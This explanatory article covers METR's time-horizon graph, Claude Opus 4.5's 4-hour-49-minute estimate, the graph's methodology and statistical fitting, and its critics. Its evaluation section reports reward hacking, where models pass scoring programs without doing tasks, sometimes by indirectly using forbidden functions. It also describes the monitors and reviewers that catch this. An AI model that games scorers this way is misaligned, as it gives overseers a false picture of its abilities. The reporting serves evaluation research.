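# Claude Opus 4.5 and METR's task-length graph

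## What does METR's task-length graph measure?

Claude Opus 4.5 is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released in November 2025. On 19 December 2025, METR, a nonprofit research organisation, estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about 4 hours 49 minutes. This was the highest figure METR had published. METR added it to a graph it had been extending since March 2025, which plots each AI model's release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on the vertical axis. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled human takes.

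The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each equal step upward multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, and a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line. The scale also keeps differences between early models visible. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model at the graph's left edge, has a time horizon of about two seconds. On a linear axis tall enough to include Opus 4.5, the first several years of models would look flat along the bottom.

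METR (pronounced "meter") stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2022 as a division of the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent in December 2023. METR studies AI agents, which are models that use tools to act over many steps, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations provide most of its funding, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies. However, AI companies do give it substantial free access to their models, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

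### Human working time, not running time

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which presented the first set of results, reported a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

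METR's graph shows how long a person would need for tasks that an AI gets right half the time. It does not show how long the AI can run unattended, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR web page that holds the current graph, explains in the first of its frequently asked questions. The two figures can differ widely. OpenAI had watched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its coding model from November 2025, work on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests, while METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, complained to MIT Technology Review of people "reading too much into the graph".

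Task length here means the length of a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish within an hour. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR looked at how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The 50% figure is therefore less informative than it seems about one particular two-hour job, which may well be of a kind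 the model always gets right or always gets wrong. A 99% horizon would be more useful to someone who wants a model for such a job, but METR does not publish one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty ones could badly distort the estimate.

A more basic worry is whether time is a good measure of difficulty. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, discussed this with Daniel Filan (2026) in *47*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Filan pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the second is surely harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of its measure. He said models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can, but still failed at errands slightly harder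 than booking a flight. Tests built on questions that require more and more expertise miss that weakness. The time a suitably trained person needs may more closely track the number of actions a task requires, and so something like agency, though Rein called this an open area and did not want to over-claim.

### The 170 tasks

Throughout 2025, METR placed models on the graph by their results on its original task suite, TH1. The suite has 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, each assigned a length of eight hours. The other 66 tasks are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of a programmer's work that take between one and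 30 seconds.

In one of the SWAA questions, the model must pick which of four files most likely contains a password, going only by their names. A person needs a few seconds to choose "credentials.txt". A task that takes a person 56 minutes is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests financial trades against past data. The model must make it about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, while keeping all of the program's functions. Kwa and colleagues say that a task could plausibly be a standalone project worth paying for once it takes around an hour.

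The suite needs the very short SWAA tasks to distinguish between early models. HCAST's shortest tasks take about a minute, and GPT-3, from 2020, failed everything longer than that. METR's staff wrote the SWAA questions before seeing how any model did on them. The original suite has comparatively few long tasks; METR (2026) counted 14 with an estimated length of eight hours or more.

A program scores every task automatically, and at least one person has completed each task, which shows that the instructions are sufficient. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that models do not train on them. Nearly all of them involve a computer program because, Rein told Filan, METR most fears dangerous capabilities in software, cybersecurity and AI research, which are also the areas AI developers work hardest on. Such tasks are also easier to test, since a few lines of code can check whether a program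 runs but not whether a short story is good. Rein accepted that this choice may make the models look more capable than they would on other kinds of work, which developers have given less attention.

### How METR times people

METR measures how long a task takes humans by paying skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt it. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, averaging about five years' experience, and most attended one of the world's top hundred universities. For HCAST, they work in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. Kwa and colleagues had 286 usable successes from about 460 such attempts.

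The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of people's successful attempts. The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the ordinary average is two and a half hours and the geometric mean is two. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicts the models' success better than the ordinary average does.

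METR set human times differently for the other two collections. Its own employees timed the SWAA questions with a web application that stops the clock when an answer is chosen, because the usual set-up adds seconds of overhead and some of these tasks take less than two seconds. RE-Bench problems have no natural end, because the result can always be improved a little, so METR sets the human time at eight hours. A model passes if it matches the average score of baseliners who worked for between seven and nine hours. Kwa and colleagues list the source of the human time for 169 tasks, of which 148 have times from baselines. No baseliner had succeeded under proper conditions on the other 21, all in HCAST, so METR's researchers estimated the times from looser trial runs and similar tasks. Rein thought that one of these 21 was a task to break a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting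 data.

Discarding the failed attempts probably makes the human times too short on the longer tasks, where baseliners often succeeded less than half the time and only those who succeeded were counted. Kwa and colleagues accepted this partly because many failures came from boredom, interruption or a pay scheme that made it worthwhile to guess quickly, or give up, and move on to the next task. When they applied the same method to the baseliners, they got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR was paying these people to spend up to eight hours. They regard that figure as artificially low.

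The baseliners have never seen the code before, which causes an error in the other direction by lengthening their times. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, a baseliner could spend a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR thinks its human times are, on the whole, likely too long for someone who does equivalent work every day.

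### One evaluation from start to finish

METR first gets access to the model, which involves security controls and debugging an unfamiliar interface if the model is unreleased. Its staff then try the model on a small development set of tasks that do not count towards the result. They use these tasks to choose the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step, and to fix whatever makes the model fail for trivial reasons. In one basic scaffold from the 2025 paper, the model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. They repeat this until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance.

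The choice of scaffold can make a large difference. Using its usual scaffold, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, the estimate was under an hour. The two trials did not use exactly the same tasks, and METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different style of work.

After settling on a scaffold, METR runs the model six independent times on each task in the main set, for about a thousand runs in all. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest limit METR had used at that point, though anything beyond five million helped only modestly. The runs should take a day, but METR has to restart some of them when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

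METR then searches for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. For instance, one RE-Bench problem forbids certain ready-made functions, but models sometimes use them indirectly in ways the scorer cannot detect. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches and other language models, and human reviewers make the final decision. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor checked 385 runs and flagged 27. Reviewers judged 14 of these to be real cheating and marked them as failures, which lowered the 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The effect was far larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's June 2026 estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success.

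Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes humans, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have spoiled the results and that it should ideally run the tests again. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI two days later. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR says the review concerned trade secrets and changed no conclusions, but warns readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

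### The March 2025 paper

The graph first appeared in the paper by Kwa, West and colleagues. They wanted to solve a familiar problem with AI tests: each one is useful for only a few years. At first every model fails, and later every model passes, so a test hard enough to challenge the models of 2025 can't measure those of 2019. They used the time a task takes humans to put very different kinds of tasks on a single scale.

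Kwa and colleagues began with models from 2023 and 2024 and only the longer tasks. The time horizon seemed to double about every six months, but the error bars were very wide, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling about every three months. They did not trust either figure enough to extrapolate from it, so they wrote the SWAA questions and added older models, going back to GPT-2. This gave them 13 leading models over six years, and they ran each model about eight times on each task. GPT-2 could not operate the scaffold, so they gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. That seems fair, since the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero on those tasks.

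The time a task takes humans was a good guide to how difficult models find it. The logarithm of that time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success from task to task. The best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). A fit to the 2023–2025 models on the longer tasks alone gave a similar doubling time of 191 days, which is some reassurance that the short questions did not produce the trend. METR thought growth might have sped up in 2024 but could not clearly distinguish this from noise.

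Kwa and colleagues also read through failed runs to see what had changed. Of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from late 2023, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, OpenAI's December 2024 model. But o1 gave up too early more often, possibly because the tasks it still failed were harder. By simply extending the trend line, they projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They gave many warnings about this projection, chiefly that tidy, self-contained tasks may be a poor guide to ordinary work.

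### The records before Opus 4.5

The model in the top place changed four times between the paper's publication and the release of Opus 4.5. When GPT-5's score came out in August, a forum user, tdko, compared it with the earlier records of o3 and Grok 4. The table gives METR's original estimates for those three models and for the first and last to hold the top place. METR later recomputed some of these estimates, so some sources give slightly different numbers.

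| Model | Developer | METR's estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat GPT-5 by only 25 minutes, or 18%, and its estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, against 26 for GPT-5. METR (2026) has since advised against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, so the order of the last two rows means little. The rise from under an hour to well over two and a half hours in about eight months is harder to attribute to chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite,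 and that shifts every model's estimate in the same direction.

METR used the November figure to assess whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, become able to automate AI research or keep themselves running outside human control. It extended the company's trend using deliberately aggressive assumptions and reached a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger, provided that no sudden breakthrough broke the trend.

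## What did METR report about Claude Opus 4.5, and how was it received?

METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, exactly a month after its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The new 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was 78% longer than the previous record. None of the four earlier increases in the record was larger than about 56%.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets such an interval by randomly resampling its tasks and runs many times, recalculating the horizon each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom for Opus 4.5, compared with less than five times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The bottom is one minute below METR's July estimate for Grok 4. The November interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 5 hours 50 minutes, so the Opus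 4.5 estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was already a plausible value for the older model. This overlap makes the lead look a little less certain than it is, because the errors in the two estimates are largely correlated.

METR did not believe the upper end of the interval. It said that its suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit on the model's horizon, but that it would be surprised if further investigation showed a 50% horizon above 20 hours. It based that judgment on its staff's experience working with Opus 4.5, the model's results on particular tasks (including some outside the suite) and its scores on other tests. This left a wide range open, since METR did not say whether a horizon of eight or 12 hours would also surprise it.

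METR also said that it was updating the suite, which it had begun doing before Opus 4.5 had a score. In a progress report for November, METR (2025) noted that most of the tasks behind its original calculations took people eight hours or less and that leading models could already complete many of them, so it was building longer ones.

### An 80% horizon of 27 minutes

Opus 4.5 did not set a record at the stricter 80% success rate, where its horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Progress on this measure had been slower all year. According to tdko, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record before GPT-5, at 20 minutes. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, compared with about four to seven times for earlier record-holders.

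METR attributed the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons to Opus 4.5 doing comparatively well on the longer tasks, which flattened its success curve. Part of the gap may also come from the type of curve METR fits. When METR (2026) tried reasonable alternatives on recent models, some lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and some raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Changes that large would put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at a little over three hours and its 80% horizon at a little under one hour.

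In August, a forum user replying to tdko looked up the fast-growth curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. The curve required an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025, and the user doubted that any model would get there. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a ninth of that length. The December headline used the other figure, so someone who remembered only "four hours by the end of the year" could have thought the forecast had come true.

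### Rivals without a score

METR called the result "our highest published time horizon to date" and said in the same sentence that it was still working through evaluations of other recent models. Three of those models were obvious competitors. The table shows when each model came out and when METR added it to the graph.

| Model | Developer | Released | Added to METR's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
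| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI | 18 December 2025 | not added by May 2026 |

When METR made its announcement, GPT-5.2-Codex had been out for one day and GPT-5.2 for eight. That was too little time for METR's usual evaluation unless it had received the models early. But Gemini 3 Pro came out six days before Opus 4.5 and got its score more than six weeks later than Opus 4.5 did.

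METR says it has limited capacity and cannot promise to evaluate every notable release. It tends to prioritize evaluations that inform an assessment of the risks from autonomous AI, though it sometimes measures a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the result. It warns readers not to treat the graph as a complete record of the most capable models.

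Other evidence from the time suggests that the warning was needed. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives the model 152 on this index and ranks it second of the 148 models tracked when it was released. Google DeepMind's model of 18 November has 153. The one-point difference is trivial, but these scores don't support the idea that Anthropic was far ahead of everyone else in December. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* nevertheless called the METR result the highest score ever recorded, without mentioning the models METR had not yet scored.

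### Those who were impressed

In *AI #148*, the Christmas issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that Opus 4.5 had done so well on the graph that "they're going to need longer tasks", and pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-Codex had not yet been scored. He also argued that the graph's end point is an AI that can do any coding task a human can, so even an infinite time horizon would not show how well the AI did at everything else.

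He still found the trend frightening. If AI can do the coding that AI research depends on, it can help build systems with the missing abilities, and the gaps would not last long. He also thought that Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, was getting close to the point where a smarter model would do no better on many coding tasks. That is one heavy user's impression, but it is not based on METR's tasks.

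Some sceptics changed their minds. One commenter on the forum LessWrong had bet Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, that time horizons would level off before reaching eight hours. After METR's result, the commenter wrote "guess I was wrong" and expected to lose. The bet was still open because Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was well short of eight hours, but a jump of more than two hours in a month is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

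Enthusiasm also led to some misreporting. Mowshowitz wrote that METR thought the model's true horizon was higher than 4 hours 49 minutes. METR had said only that it could not confidently rule out much higher values. A shortage of long tasks makes the estimate less certain, and the true figure could be lower or higher.

AI Insight Solutions (2025), in a roundup of the month's AI engineering news, went further. It reported METR as saying that Opus 4.5 had "essentially saturated" the benchmark and that METR would have to revise its methodology. A test is saturated when its hardest tasks no longer separate the strongest models. Opus 4.5 had not reached that point on the longest tasks. By one forum user's reading of METR's charts, it failed every task between 16 and 32 hours long. METR also did not announce a change of method. It promised new tasks, and the larger suite it released the following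 month used the same methodology.

### Fourteen tasks

The most influential criticism came the next day, in Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* (2025). Goel praised METR for drawing attention to long tasks, but wrote "I'm tired of what is being inferred from this plot". He objected that people were changing their forecasts, their research priorities and probably their investments because of very few tasks. During 2025 the best models' 50% horizons had risen from about one hour to about four, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

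The Decoder incorrectly reported this as meaning that the METR test "only covers 14 samples". METR fits each model's success curve to all 170 tasks, of which 14 take people between one and four hours. By coincidence, METR also counted 14 tasks of eight hours or longer, so the same figure can appear in two different complaints about the suite.

Goel used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how much a few tasks can matter. It succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, which would suggest a 50% horizon of more than an hour. METR's estimate was 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. There were only six such tasks, most of them capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Goel suspected that Anthropic had avoided training its models on hacking for safety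 reasons, in which case the low figure reflected that policy as well as a lack of ability.

METR keeps most of its tasks private, but it has published a description of what each HCAST task is about. A developer could therefore raise its model's score by buying or generating training problems on those topics, chiefly cybersecurity and machine learning. One or two more successes would noticeably lengthen the horizon. Goel did not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Developers have commercial reasons to train models on such work, and OpenAI had said it was doing so for its Codex models. Rein accepted the broader concern that METR's choice of subjects may make the models look more capable than they are.

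This is a good argument against reading the graph as a measure of AI in general, but it explains less about Opus 4.5 in particular. When Goel repeated the point about hacking tasks in the discussion of METR's announcement, another commenter replied that the new model had gained most on tasks of between four and 16 hours and was still weak on those of two to four hours, where the hacking exercises are. Goel answered that with so few tasks it is hard to learn anything from one bracket. That is true, but it also makes it harder to attribute the jump to any particular kind of training. Goel's post had also allowed that Opus 4.5 might have got some of the tasks of eight hours or more right through luck or because its training matched them too closely.

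### METR's staff reply

Goel also had a more technical objection. Goel could reproduce the graph's steady exponential growth using only each model's overall success rate, ignoring which tasks it had solved. The time horizon might therefore add little to an ordinary test score, and the exponential growth might result from METR's choice of a logistic curve.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, responded to the objection about the logistic curve. The employee replaced the curve with a deliberately crude straight-line formula and still found exponential growth, though with huge error bars. The employee thought the growth was exponential because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, while the models' raw scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate. Each extra few points therefore multiplies the length of task a model can handle. Another reader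 had tried a method that assumes no particular curve and uses only the tasks close to a given length. It gave somewhat wider intervals and a similar trend. Goel accepted the point about the curve but still considered the choice of topics the more serious problem.

The first half of the objection held up better. A commenter listed the raw scores: about 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. On METR's scale, the nine-point gap between o3 and Opus 4.5 makes Opus 4.5's horizon about three times as long. The commenter doubted that Opus 4.5 was really twice as good at software engineering as Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, and noted that nobody would call one programmer three times as good as another for scoring 75% instead of 65%. But a horizon three times as long means only that a model can handle tasks three times as long at the same success rate. How much more useful that makes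 the model is a separate question. The commenter did not blame METR for the excitement, since it had printed the error bars on the graph.

### How far ahead of schedule?

Others tried to work out how much of the jump was real by comparing it with different tests. One forum commenter took the rate at which Anthropic's mid-sized model had improved between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, assumed that the larger Opus models were improving at the same rate, and asked how early Opus 4.5 had reached each of its scores. The results were uneven:

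| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with the expected date |
|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | about 4.5 months early |
| Raw success rate on METR's tasks | about 2.4 months early |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 1.3 months early |
| SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software | about on time |
| METR's 80% horizon | about 1 month late |

The 50% horizon is the outlier, and the commenter concluded that a more realistic value was 190 to 210 minutes. Someone commenting on Goel's post reached a similar view from the success rates at each task length. They thought Opus 4.5 was one or two months ahead of expectations and that much of the remaining jump was an artefact of curve fitting.

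These calculations depend on a guess that two lines of models improve in step, and on a baseline of only two Sonnet models. But they use evidence from outside METR's suite and, like METR's alternative curves, suggest that the headline figure was more likely too high than too low. Even the lowest of these calculations, 190 minutes, would have been a record, about half an hour above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's published estimate.

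One of the March 2025 paper's main authors also replied to Goel. The author disagreed with some of Goel's claims but put the number and range of tasks near the top of a list of reasons why people overrate time horizons. METR published the full list on 22 January 2026. In it, the author wrote that the most important results were the long-run growth rate and the date at which it would lead to month-long tasks, not any one model's exact horizon. The author had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

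## How do test results become a figure of 4 hours 49 minutes?

METR took the figure of 4 hours 49 minutes from the success curve it had fitted to Claude Opus 4.5's results on all 170 tasks, not from a single task of that length.

### The formula

The curve is simplest to write in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4, and one that succeeds half the time has odds of 1. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount each time a task doubles in length:

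ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's human time, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term log₂(h ÷ t) is the number of doublings from t to h. METR estimates h and β separately for each model.

If a task's human time equals h, no doublings separate them and the right-hand side is zero. The odds are then 1 and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds drop with each doubling of human time. The larger β is, the fewer doublings it takes for a model to go from almost certain success to almost certain failure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses natural logarithms of time, which makes β 1.44 times larger but leaves every prediction the same.

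The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. At 80% success, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 1.386 ÷ β doublings below the 50% horizon.

The formula uses only one fact about a task, the time it takes a human, and only the ratio of that time to h matters. Doubling the time therefore lowers a model's predicted odds of success by the same factor, whether from four minutes to eight or from four hours to eight.

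### Fitting the curve

METR first scores every run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks award partial scores, so METR sets a pass mark for them that is meant to represent human performance. When Kwa and colleagues kept the partial scores instead, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They thought this overstated recent models' abilities, because averaging half marks on a task is usually easier than matching a person half the time.

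METR then chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. This method, called maximum likelihood, penalizes a wrong prediction more the closer it was to certainty. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as heavily as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%.

Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one can often do the rest. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1 ÷ √*n*, so nine similar tasks count as three. The 66 very short SWAA questions fall into five families, so together they count as at most about 18 tasks. METR found that removing these weights would change its time horizons by less than 10%.

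### Two slopes compared

METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizons were 162 and 32 minutes. These four numbers are enough to recover both models' curves.

For Opus 4.5, 289 ÷ 27 is 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings. The log-odds fall by 1.386 over that distance, so β is 1.386 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 162 ÷ 32 is 5.06, or 2.34 doublings, and β is about 0.59. Put another way, when a task doubles in length, Opus 4.5 loses about a third of its odds of success and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max loses about 45%. (Both slopes were probably a little too flat, because of an error in the fit that METR corrected in March 2026.)

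The curves cross where the two formulas give the same answer:

0.405 × log₂(289 ÷ t) = 0.592 × log₂(162 ÷ t)

Solving this gives a human time of about 46 minutes, at which both models have a predicted success rate of 74%. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, log₂(289 ÷ 480) is −0.73. Multiplying that by 0.405 gives log-odds of −0.30 for Opus 4.5, or a success rate of 43%. The same steps for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max give log-odds of −0.93 and a success rate of 28%.

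| Human time | Opus 4.5, predicted success | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 46 minutes | 74% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |
| 30 hours | 26% | 11% |

The older model's predicted success rate is a few percentage points higher on tasks shorter than about 45 minutes. Opus 4.5 has the higher predicted rate on all longer tasks, by a much wider margin.

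### What a flatter curve means

The flatter the curve, the less a task's length predicts whether the model will succeed. Opus 4.5's success rate did not fall steadily as tasks got longer. In the LessWrong thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, one commenter noted that the model succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours and about half of those of four to 16 hours. The fitted curve has to fall as tasks get longer, so it overestimates success on the shorter group (58% for a task of just under three hours) and underestimates it on the longer group (43% for a task of eight hours).

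Some of the flatness comes from differences between tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with its human time. One standard deviation of the difficulty that human time didn't explain was equivalent to making a task 4.7 times longer. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder for AI than usual is therefore about as difficult as a typical 47-minute one. When easy and hard tasks are mixed at every length, average success declines slowly as tasks get longer, even if the model's success on each task is predictable.

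This makes it risky to read the curve as a description of what happens during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, which would give it a half-life like a radioactive atom's. The 50% horizon would then be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it is 10.7 times as long.

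Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve, in which a shape value of 1 means constant risk and a lower value means the risk falls as the task goes on. The value was 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and Ord dropped the idea of a constant risk. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that mixing easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task never changed, so Opus 4.5's flat curve isn't evidence that the model becomes steadier the longer it works. Telling the two explanations apart requires repeated runs of the same tasks.

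### How doing better can lower the 80% horizon

Thomas Kwa, first author of the March 2025 paper, warned in METR's January 2026 list of limitations that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model does better on tasks it usually fails. This can happen because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately.

Plotting log-odds against doublings of human time turns the curve into a straight line, which makes the reason easier to see. Raising the points at the far right tilts the line and lowers its left end.

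An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A line passes exactly through all three points, giving a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Its successor does just as well on the first two groups but succeeds on 50% of the eight-hour tasks. Fitting the line again by maximum likelihood, with equal weights, gives a 50% horizon of about five hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon falls by nearly half even though the successor still completes 80% of the half-hour tasks and does no worse on the longer ones.

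METR gave a similar explanation for Opus 4.5, saying that the model did comparatively well on longer tasks. The formula is also symmetrical, so the 20% horizon is as many doublings above the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is below it. For Opus 4.5, that puts the 20% horizon at about 52 hours, well beyond the longest task in the suite.

Failures on short tasks can also flatten the curve. The commenter in the LessWrong thread observed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had succeeded at every task shorter than a minute, and wondered whether Opus 4.5 would have had a far longer 80% horizon if it had done the same. METR later tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, by changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results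 were strictly better than the real ones. The 50% horizon fell substantially only for Opus 4.6, so failures on easy tasks probably did not inflate Opus 4.5's headline figure by much, though they may have lowered its 80% horizon.

METR also has evidence against estimating a separate slope for each model. It left out one task family at a time, fitted various curves to the remaining tasks, and checked how well each curve predicted the omitted results. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models. Curves with the same slope never cross, so whichever model leads at 50% also leads at 80%, and by the same factor. With a shared slope, December's split result, in which Opus 4.5 was well ahead on one measure and slightly behind on the other, could not arise. That split may be due more to noise in the slopes than to any real difference in reliability.

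There is also some disagreement about what an 80% horizon should mean. It could be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or of completing one picked at random. Random tasks include some very hard ones, which lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a horizon of about 21 minutes under the first definition and less than one minute under the second, while METR had reported 15 minutes.

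Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition, because it pools all the tasks of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. The statistician suspected that Moss's figures were so low because Moss had counted errors in METR's estimated human times as real variation in difficulty. Because careful analysts' estimates differ this much, the five-minute difference between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max means very little.

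### Why there is no 99% horizon

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. At 99%, the horizon is about seven seconds for Opus 4.5 and 45 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These numbers depend far more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what METR observed, so they are of little use for planning.

Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's entire original suite. The number is so large because a model that fails 1% of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so a much smaller set could hardly distinguish 99% reliability from 97%. The tasks would also have to be varied enough to include whatever causes the model to fail in ordinary use.

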